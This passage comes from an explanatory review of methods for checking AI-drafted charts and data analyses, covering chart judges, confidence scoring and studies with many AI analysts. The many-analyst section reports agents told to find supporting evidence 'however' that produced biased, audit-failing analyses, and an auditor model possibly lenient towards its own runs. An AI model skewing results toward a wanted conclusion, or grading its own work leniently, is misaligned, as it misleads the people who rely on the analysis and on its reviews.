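*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias when it asked 26 models to accept or reject 650 charts that other models had reproduced from an image or edited on request. On edited charts, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 95% of the good ones but also 36% of the faulty ones, and GPT-5.2 accepted 30% of the faulty ones. GPT-5.2 was stricter on reproduced charts, accepting only 16% of the faulty ones but rejecting 35% of the good ones. In one case, a model confirmed the requested edit but missed unwanted changes elsewhere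 in the chart, which are common after a repair.

Some models could not reliably compare two charts. Wu and colleagues showed models 1,003 pairs of charts, each in both orders, and gave credit only if the model picked the better chart both times. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 54%. DeepSeek-VL, a small open model, chose the first chart shown 99.9% of the time.

So models tended to find something wrong when asked whether a chart was misleading, and many tended to approve when asked whether it met a request. The charts also differed, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a team can't assume that a checker's error rates will be the same on its own charts. It should first test the checker on charts it knows to be sound and others it knows to be faulty. The newest model in these tests dates from March 2026, and current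 models may do better.

### MisVisFix: detecting, explaining and correcting

MisVisFix, built by Das and Mueller, finds problems in a chart and tries to repair them. A user uploads an image, and Claude 3.7 extracts the data, title and labels. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 then check the chart for 74 known problems, sort what they find into major, minor and potential issues, and explain why each one matters. When the user points to an issue, the dashboard highlights the relevant part of the chart. Each model also writes Python code for a corrected version. The user can compare both corrected versions with the original and ask for further changes in a chat window.

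Das and Mueller tested the system on 360 misleading and 90 sound charts. Of the issues it reported, 94% were real, and it found 98% of the issues present. On the same two measures, the same models scored 72% and 66% without the structured instructions. VizLinter, a rule checker for charts written in Vega-Lite, scored 67% and 56%, but the researchers could run it on only about 35% of the charts, after rebuilding those charts' specifications by hand. The corrected charts fixed 82.5% of the issues identified.

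These scores are much higher than those in the other tests, but there are reasons to discount them. Four fifths of the charts were misleading, and the 94% counts issues rather than charts, so it doesn't show how often sound charts were wrongly flagged. The misleading charts also came from a public collection that Tonglet and colleagues used only in part, discarding images that named the fault or showed a corrected version alongside. Any such images left in the MisVisFix test would have been easy to get right.

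Five visualization experts rated the system's detection accuracy at 8.5 out of 10. They also said it sometimes flagged accepted conventions, such as axes in financial charts that deliberately start above zero.

Correcting a chart can introduce new errors, because the system redraws it from numbers that Claude read off the image. If Claude misreads a bar, the new chart may be better designed but show the wrong value. Users can avoid this by uploading the original dataset, though even with the full order table, Alex could not tell whether "items" meant units or products.

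### Checking a statistic against a plot

A correct statistic can still give the wrong impression, for example when one extreme value produces most of a correlation. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, built a system called EDAgent to look for such cases. They call the method statistical-visual verification, and it has four steps:

1. A model writes code to calculate the statistics, and the system runs it and keeps the output.
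2. A model names something that could make a finding misleading, such as an outlier or a very small group.
3. The system draws a chart that would reveal that problem.
4. GPT-5.1 compares the chart with the finding and decides whether to keep the original interpretation, qualify it or reconsider it.

In a dataset of passenger cars, EDAgent's first step found a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales, which suggests that more powerful cars sell somewhat less. The scatterplot showed the Dodge Viper far from the rest, with about 450 horsepower and low sales, while the other cars formed a cloud with no clear trend. EDAgent kept the correlation but warned that one car might account for much of it. Recalculating without the Viper would test this, but EDAgent can't do so because its steps run in one direction and a chart cannot trigger a new calculation.

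In a dataset of house prices, the mean rose from 4.95 million for three bedrooms to 5.73 million for four. The median rose less, so EDAgent attributed part of the increase to a few expensive houses.

This workflow checks how a number is interpreted but mostly doesn't check the number itself. If the first step added up units to answer Alex's question, the later steps would examine how those units were distributed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that generated code can run even when it uses the wrong variable.

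The evaluation covers 87 reports on public datasets. GPT-5.1 scored each report once, from 1 to 5, on six criteria. It gave the top score to 93% of reports for connecting statistics with charts, 87% for factual consistency and 53% for warning about problems in the data. The lower share for warnings suggests a weakness in step 2, since the system can't examine a problem that no model has named.

The high scores are weak evidence that the method works. GPT-5.1 helped produce the reports it scored, and it was given only a sample of facts calculated from the data. Fu and colleagues did not compare EDAgent with another system or with human ratings. They also did not plant errors to see how many EDAgent would catch, or compare its reports with ones written without the visual check. They therefore did not test whether the extra steps make a report more accurate.

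### When a model checks its own work

Fu and colleagues concede that shared errors may have inflated their scores. The same risk applies to any check that uses a model similar to the one that wrote the draft. A model that interpreted "items" as units when drawing Alex's chart may do so again when checking it, and then report that everything matches. Repeating the check helps only in some cases. Wu and colleagues had models judge the same chart up to nine times and took the majority verdict. This helped GPT-5.2 with edited charts and Gemini 3 Pro with reproduced ones, but most open models improved little or got slightly worse.

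The usual proposal is to derive the check independently, by giving the checker the question and the source data but not the draft's code, answer or explanation. How much this helps depends on how many errors the checker shares with the drafts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that the checker also gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the drafts' errors, the two will agree on 810 correct answers and at most 10 wrong ones, so about 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the checker instead repeats 80 of the drafts' 100 errors, they agree on 880 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so about 8% are wrong. The checker is 90% accurate in both cases, but in the second, the answers it agrees with are only slightly more reliable than unchecked drafts, 10% of which are wrong.

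*Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChartCynics, a system that uses separate checks to answer questions about misleading charts. In one path, a model inspects enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without seeing the question, so that it can't pick out evidence to fit a particular answer. A second path reads the printed numbers and labels into a table, and a third step reconciles the two. The system answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 46% for the model it was built on. The researchers credit 23 of the 29 points gained to a round of training, so the result isn't clear evidence that separating the checks helps. Both paths also start from the same image, so neither could detect that Alex's chart counts the wrong thing.

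Two models that share an input don't provide an independent check. In MisVisFix, Claude and GPT each redraw the chart, but both can repeat a value that Claude misread during extraction. A second program written by a different model won't help Alex if its instructions say to add up the units. The checker must start by interpreting the question independently, and if the question is ambiguous, it should state what it counted or ask.

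Agreement between two independent calculations shows only that their results are consistent. Two programs could both correctly count two returned products in a table and both miss returns that arrived after the company exported it. A disagreement is often more useful. If a draft gives 5 and the check gives 2, the reviewer can't yet tell which is right, but has a reason to open that draft first and a specific question to settle.

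## Measuring a model's confidence and testing the number

When an independent check disagrees with a draft, the reviewer knows there is a question to resolve. A confidence score is meant to give a similar signal for every draft. Some scores need only an extra line in the prompt, while others need repeated runs or access to the model's internals that customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

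### Scores from a single answer

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be right, then divide the number by 100 to get the score. This is called stated confidence, or verbalized confidence. It works with any model and costs almost nothing, but the number is generated text. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, caution that it may partly reflect the prompt's wording and how the model follows instructions, rather than underlying uncertainty.

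A second method, P(True), has the model judge its own answer. After the model answers, a new prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score comes from the model's raw preference for each possible next word, a number called a logit. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, raises e to the power of each logit, adds the results for the different spellings of "True" to get T, does the same for "False" to get F, and calculates:

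P(True) = T / (T + F)

If "True" has a logit of 2 and "False" has a logit of 0, T is about 7.4 and F is 1, so the score is 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88.

A third method uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its original answer. Software can multiply them, average them, average their logarithms or take the lowest. This requires no further output from the model if the provider releases the probabilities, but the result can measure the wrong thing. Once a model has written "adding the units in the returned orders, 2 + 3 =", the next token is almost certain to be 5. The high probability of that token reflects confidence in the sum. The doubtful step was the decision to add units at all, which came several sentences earlier.

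### Scores from repeated answers

Models usually pick each token partly at random, and one family of scores measures how much the answers vary as a result. The software asks the question N times, finds the most common answer and calculates:

agreement = (number of samples that match the most common answer) / N

Suppose the AI assistant answers Alex's question about returned items five times and gives 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2. Four of the five answers match, so agreement is 0.80.

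Semantic entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. It first groups answers by meaning, so that "5", "five" and "5 items" count as one answer. If pₖ is the share of samples in group k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

H is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and log₂ N when all N differ. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) converts H into a confidence score using 1 − H / log₂ N. In Alex's case, the groups hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the five samples, so H is 0.72. Since log₂ 5 is 2.32, the score is 1 − 0.72 / 2.32 = 0.69.

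The two scores can rank answers differently. The samples 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 and the samples 5, 5, 5, 2, 8 both have an agreement of 0.60, but their entropy-based scores are 0.58 and 0.41, because the second set contains three different answers and the first contains two.

For Alex, both scores wrongly suggest that 5 is probably right. The correct answer is 2, which appeared once. If the fifth sample had also been 5, both scores would have been 1.00, because repeated sampling detects unstable answers but not a consistent misreading.

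Wang measured how common consistent errors are on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered each question once, and Wang compared that answer with eight new samples. When all eight samples matched the first answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Wang estimates that the automatic grading mislabels 4% to 6% of answers, so some of these apparent errors may be grading mistakes, but most must be real.

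The share of errors that repetition misses varies widely by model. In nearly two thirds of its errors, Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time, compared with about one in eight for Llama. A team that tested agreement on Llama and then switched to Qwen would lose most of its protection, even though Qwen is more accurate.

Voss varies the input instead. The software gives the model the same table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) with random sampling turned off, then calculates the share of the four answers that match the most common one. Because the data are identical, a model that reads the table correctly should give the same answer each time. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did.

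Format agreement takes four runs, compared with five for Voss's other repetition scores. It requires a table small enough to paste into a prompt, and an assistant that queries a company database never receives most of the rows. It also wouldn't help Alex much, because "items" is just as ambiguous in all four formats.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be judged in two ways. The first is calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by score and finding the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE).

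| Bin | Answers | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Lower scores | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The bins here are the same size, so the calibration error is 0.15. Different bins can give a different figure for the same answers, so some researchers prefer the Brier score, which doesn't use bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the total, and a right one adds 0.01. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

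The second quality is discrimination, or how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.95 and 0.85, and two wrong ones score 0.90 and 0.80. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all but 0.85 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 0.75.

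A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and every answer gets 0.70, calibration is perfect but AUROC is 0.5. The reviewer knows that 30 answers are wrong but can't tell which ones from the scores. If every correct answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one gets 0.98, calibration is very poor, but the reviewer could find every error by checking the lowest-scored answers first.

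Rescaling can improve calibration but not AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example with four answers, the average score is 0.875 although only half the answers are correct. Subtracting 0.35 from every score lowers the average to 0.525, much closer to the actual accuracy of 0.5. The order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.75.

Voss shows the same thing with stated confidence from Llama-3.3-70B. The standard repair, Platt scaling, uses answers already known to be right or wrong to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic probability. It cut the calibration error from 0.315 to 0.029, but AUROC stayed at 0.518, barely better than chance. In effect, the scaling replaced near certainty about every answer with the model's average accuracy.

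Better ranking requires new information. When Voss added table size, column types and question complexity to the formula, AUROC rose to 0.619. Llama got more questions wrong when they were complicated or the table was long, but its stated confidence did not reflect that.

### Stated confidence and repetition on table questions

Voss compared these methods on five models, most released in 2024. The main test was WikiTableQuestions, with 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. The models read each table as text and answered without writing a query or drawing a chart.

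| Model | Answers correct | Average stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Every model was overconfident by 23 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors, because it was close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. (Voss tested format agreement for GPT-4o on only 500 of the questions.)

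The second test, TableBench, has 836 harder questions that involve numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. No model got more than 43% right. For the four models Voss tested most fully, the two self-assessment methods (stated confidence and P(True)) had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.76. The three perturbation methods (agreement, semantic entropy and format agreement) had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86.

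Those ranges don't overlap, but the advantage is smaller for some models than the ranges suggest. For GPT-4o-mini, format agreement reached 0.776 and stated confidence 0.747, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary agreement scored higher, at 0.83.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception because its stated confidence ranked answers on the Wikipedia tables better than format agreement did. When it was asked to judge its own answers in a second step, a method called P(True), AUROC dropped from 0.81 to 0.51. On TableBench, the AUROC of P(True) fell to 0.42, so wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. P(True) still had a lower calibration error there than stated confidence (0.18 against 0.32), so choosing between the two on calibration alone would have meant choosing the worse ranking.

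The perturbation methods catch partly different errors. For Llama on the Wikipedia tables, combining all three raised AUROC from about 0.74 for the best single method to 0.82. That takes at least nine runs per question, which is easier to justify for a figure going to a board meeting than for every casual query.

### Stated confidence in 2026 models

Newer models have replaced all five. The tests of these newer models mostly measure only stated confidence, on other kinds of question, so they can't show whether repetition still has the same advantage on tables. They show that some newer models are still overconfident and that the degree of overconfidence depends heavily on the task.

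Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions, three times each. The questions required combining facts from several files in an invented collection of financial documents. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant files, its stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%. Of those answers, 83% were correct.

Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of those were right. It was overconfident lower on the scale, where 20 answers had an average confidence of 86% but only 65% were correct. Adding irrelevant files made it somewhat overconfident at the top as well, with a stated confidence of 93.5% and 89% of answers correct.

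The true gaps are probably smaller, because Sánchez's grading program rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". With the irrelevant files included, 72% of the six models' answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisional regrading cut that share to about half. Confident errors remained under every scoring method Sánchez tried, but the exact size of the problem is uncertain because the test had only 41 questions and the grader is disputed.

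A second test used images of charts and tables, with 34 questions in three versions each. GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated. But it had stated nearly the same confidence on the documents, where it was right much less often. Its accuracy matched its confidence on the charts only because the questions were easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on the charts and got 84.3% right, while Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and getting 97.1% right. A team therefore has to test calibration on its own kind of question, because good calibration on chart reading is weak evidence of good calibration on multi-step analysis.

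ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions covering spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

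One of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst score, 0.367, even though it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it, so an upgrade can make stated confidence worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also argue that accuracy and calibration diverge, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That example is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude to three decimal places. The models that did worse than an honest guesser are better evidence.

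A poorly calibrated model can still produce a useful ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each before it began. Its average probability on the 87 that were valid and still open was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. The calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving 50% every time.

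The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise, and predicting whether a problem is solvable differs from judging a finished answer. Still, a mathematician would have saved time by using only the model's ranking and starting with the highest-ranked conjectures.

### Weighting the tokens that matter in a database query

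Many AI-drafted analyses rely on a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Token probabilities are more likely to reflect the model's uncertainty in these cases, because its decisions appear in the query itself. For example, uncertainty about whether to add up units or count products may show in the probability of the token SUM or COUNT.

Most of a query is routine, so averaging the token probabilities can hide an uncertain token. Suppose a query has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the word SUM a probability of 0.55. The average is 0.95, while the product is 0.50, which better reflects the uncertainty about SUM. But the product also falls as queries get longer. A query of 100 tokens gets only 0.37 even if each token has a probability of 0.99.

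*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compares three ways of choosing which tokens to count. Full-token confidence uses all of them. Schema-linked confidence uses only table names, column names and the values in conditions, such as "Returned". SQL-aware confidence keeps the parts that affect the result, including joins and filters, and drops spacing, redundant brackets and optional words. In the example, averaging only SUM and two other important tokens, each of those two at 0.99, would give 0.84, which makes the doubt about SUM easier to see.

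The SQL-aware method also adds together the probabilities of choices that mean the same thing. If a model gives "SELECT" a probability of 0.60 and "select" a probability of 0.39, the method adds them to get 0.99, because the two differ only in capitalization. It does the same for different ways of writing "not equal to" and for conditions whose order doesn't matter.

Queries often go wrong in the names they use. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example of a film database in which "name" could mean the actor's name or the director's. A schema-linked score would give most weight to that choice. But it would miss Alex's error if the model was uncertain about SUM, which is neither a name nor a value.

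Repeated sampling can also use the database. The software runs each sampled query and groups those that return the same rows, so queries written differently can count as agreeing. This is a sensible test, but queries that measure different things can also return the same result on some data. On Alex's three rows, a query that counts returned orders and one that counts distinct returned products both give 2. They would agree until some product was returned in two separate orders.

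Entezari Maleki and colleagues tested these methods on Spider and BIRD, two public sets of questions about databases from many fields. SQL-aware confidence with averaging did best overall, reducing calibration error by up to 16% compared with earlier methods. Among methods that need only the model's output, agreement between query results was the most reliable, but it requires running several queries for each question.

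The ranking of methods may not hold in a large company. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and Spider is easy by current standards. Dave and colleagues report that an agent built on o1-preview solved 91% of Spider but only 17% of Spider 2.0, where databases often have more than a thousand columns. If a model strongly favors the wrong one of several near-duplicate columns, it will assign a high probability to every token in that column's name.

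### Scores from activations and transcripts

A probe looks for signs of error inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Wang takes the layer two thirds of the way through the network and averages the activations over all the tokens of the response. This gives one list, h, of about 4,000 numbers. The probe then calculates:

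score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Wang fitted w and b to thousands of answers already graded right or wrong, choosing the values that best separated the two groups. The language model doesn't change. Wang then tested the probe on questions about company filings that were not in its training data.

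One test used only the answers that all eight repeat samples had confirmed. Every such answer has an agreement score of 1.00, so agreement can't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. On FinQA, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 for the three models, while the best single alternative, chosen from P(True) and the token probabilities, reached 0.55 to 0.62. So the activations contained some information about errors that the models' outputs barely showed.

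It is harder to say how much the probes detect. In a pilot, a probe trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, still reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text, so 0.625 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. A probe that read only the question, before the model began its answer, reached 0.70 to 0.73. Much of the signal may therefore reflect which questions tend to be hard, and a smaller part may reflect problems with a particular answer.

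Probes also have to be trained for each task. Moving a probe between FinQA and a second set of financial questions lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it then usually did worse than the simpler scores. Wang tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A probe needs the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through a provider's ordinary interface can't build one. Even a company with access could train a probe to flag Alex's kind of misreading only if the graded examples included such misreadings and marked them wrong.

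A separate model can instead read the record of what an agent did. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) built Sentinel for questions about hospital records, described in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. Sentinel uses two small text classifiers that read the question, the agent's reasoning, its queries and the results. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other whether the answer is correct. Song and colleagues trained both on past runs with known outcomes, then rescaled the second score into a realistic probability.

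In one case, the question concerned a patient's current hospital stay, but the agent pooled every past admission and returned the wrong value. Sentinel scored the answer low enough to withhold it. As with Alex's error, the query ran and the number looked ordinary, but a reader could see the mismatch by comparing the query with the question. Sentinel does not need access to the agent's activations, but its training data came from 6,179 questions about a single hospital database, so an analytics team would need its own collection of graded runs. The agents that Song and colleagues tested, of which GPT-4o was the strongest, are also no longer current.

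### Confidence during long agent runs

An agent that searches for the right table, tries several queries and revises its plan may take dozens of steps, so an early warning that a run is going badly would be useful. Scoring each step may not provide this warning, because even accurate scores for the steps don't determine the chance that the whole run succeeds.

Suppose a run has ten steps and each is correct 95% of the time. If errors occur independently, all ten steps are correct in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of runs, all ten steps are correct in 95% of runs. A score of 0.95 at every step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this argument formally and find that errors at different steps are linked in real runs.

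*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early in a run a model's confidence score becomes useful. Five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, answered difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The models stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs eventually succeeded.

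The halfway scores ranked the runs poorly too. None of the measures, which included stated confidence and several based on token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. All were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete. At the final step, the AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85. Stated confidence was still badly calibrated, averaging 65%, but by then it distinguished right answers from wrong ones well.

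Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to agents changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, which fell to 55% as it changed its search twice. It then found the right man and finished at 95%. The early figures applied to searches it later dropped. The question comes from the BrowseComp benchmark, where 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

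This explanation fits the finding that confidence became more closely related to success after the last change of direction. It also fits the results on programming tasks, where agents changed course less often because their earlier actions had already altered files. Halfway through those tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues did not test data analysis, which could resemble either web search or programming. An agent that only reads from a database can abandon a line of inquiry as easily as one searching the web, while an agent that builds a series of cleaned tables is more like one writing code.

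The strong final score also complicates the conclusion from Voss's tests, where repetition usually beat stated confidence. Li and colleagues compared both methods on two of their models, running each task eight times. On both web-browsing benchmarks, confidence stated at the end of a single run ranked answers better than any of the scores based on eight runs. On a set of expert-level academic questions, semantic entropy did better than stated confidence. The newer models may be better at judging their own answers. Or the final step of a long search may offer more to judge, because the agent has either found a page that confirms its answer or it hasn't, whereas an analyst's question about a table often has no such page.

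Training can improve an agent's early confidence scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of text-based games and simulated shopping tasks. The training reward included 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is one minus the Brier score, so the model maximizes its expected reward from this term by stating the true probability of success. In live runs of one game, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a separate test on recorded runs from three environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

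Most of the improvement in live runs came from recognizing which tasks were hard. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained difficult. Hathidara also built a predictor for the recorded runs that used only the step number and response length. It matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.86. Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Before adopting a sophisticated score, a team should check whether the step number works just as well.

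## When several defensible analyses give different answers

A confidence score makes sense only if the question has one correct answer, and many business questions don't. For example, if a manager asks whether refunds went up in November, two careful analysts can disagree because one counts an unusually large refund and the other leaves it out.

### Errors and defensible choices

Alex's 5 was an error because it answered a different question from the one Alex meant. A choice is defensible if the result answers the intended question and the reason for the choice doesn't depend on how the result turns out. Suppose a shop pays one refund of $115 in a month when most refunds are about $25. Leaving it out is reasonable if it came from a one-off bulk order and the manager wants to know about ordinary customers, but not if the reason is that the chart then shows the fall the manager hoped for, even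 though the chart would look the same in both cases.

The choice between a mean and a total depends on what the figure is for. A finance team planning cash flow needs the total, while a team redesigning the packaging may care more about the average refund. Adjusting for another variable can help or mislead. If November's customers bought more coats, which cost more than shirts, comparing coats with coats and shirts with shirts shows whether refunds changed for similar goods. But this comparison leaves out the effect of the shift towards coats, which may be why the shop paid out more.

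Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021) point out in their guidance on studies with many analysts that theory rarely settles the choice between defensible analyses. A result therefore often depends on what one person or a small team decided.

### Running every combination

Multiverse analysis runs many reasonable combinations of choices and reports the spread of results. Suppose the shop paid refunds of $20, $30, $30 and $40 in October, and $20, $25, $25, $25, $30 and $115 in November. Two choices with two options each give four results:

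| | Total refunded | Average refund |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $115 refund | $120 to $240, up 100% | $30 to $40, up 33% |
| Leave it out | $120 to $125, up 4% | $30 to $25, down 17% |

Only one combination of the two choices shows a fall. An analyst who started with the total of all refunds would have to change both choices to find it. If they changed only one at a time, they would see a rise every time and might call the result robust.

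Three of the four results in the table show a rise, but that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that refunds rose, because the share depends on which analyses are listed. If the analyst adds the median, which falls from $30 to $25 with or without the large refund, three of the six results show a fall. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman caution against using a multiverse to put off hard decisions. Here, the manager still has to say whether the total or the typical refund matters.

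Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, so the method used to take a lot of work. Jessica Hullman (2026) writes in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that it is now trivial, because Claude Code can replicate a paper's analysis and then add whatever variations the user wants.

### Three datasets, four models and five personas

Researchers first studied this problem with human analysts. In a 2018 project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not.

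Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the teams with AI agents. They reused the soccer data and added two datasets. The agents used data from a randomized trial of AI coding tools to test whether the tools slow programmers down. They used data from a long-running US election survey to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers specified in advance which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they had measured different things. The agents still chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit.

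The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and each received one of five personas. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The fourth was told to look for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth was given a harsher version of those instructions, in which maximizing the evidence was the primary goal, along with the words "I DONT CARE HOW".

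Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full transcript of each run, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%) passed. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs from the neutral, doubting and believing personas, but 53% and 57% from the two personas that searched for support.

Runs that passed the audit still disagreed, and their estimates on the TV news question ranged from negative to positive. Runs using the persona most strongly instructed to look for support concluded that the hypothesis was supported more often than runs using the doubting persona. The difference was 34 percentage points on the TV news question and 66 on the coding trial. The audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Results from the believing and doubting personas differed only modestly, so an instruction to look for support affected the conclusions much more than a stated opinion did.

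Passing the audit is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because the auditor, Sonnet, was also one of the four analysts. Sonnet passed 82% of its own runs and 52% of Qwen3 Coder's. It may have been the better analyst, but the study can't rule out that it was lenient towards work like its own.

### One hundred and fifty agents and one market

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Of these agents, 100 ran Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated six yearly trends and was free to choose what to measure. In the table, the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates.

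| Trend | Median estimate, % a year | Interquartile range, points | Most influential choice | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized spread (what a dealer keeps from a trade) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
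| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that counted dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume also rises when the share price does.

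Much of the variation was between the two Claude models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change predicts the next, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over short and long periods. The two models' choices differed significantly on all six questions. Gao and Xiao don't report the overall share of variation between models, which would depend on the mix of agents. If the study had used 150 Opus agents and no Sonnet agents, the disagreement over which efficiency measure to use would probably have disappeared.

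The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents and revised their work. Although 42% of agents switched to a different measure, the interquartile ranges of their estimates barely changed. Across the six questions, 28% of estimates moved closer to the median and 36% moved away.

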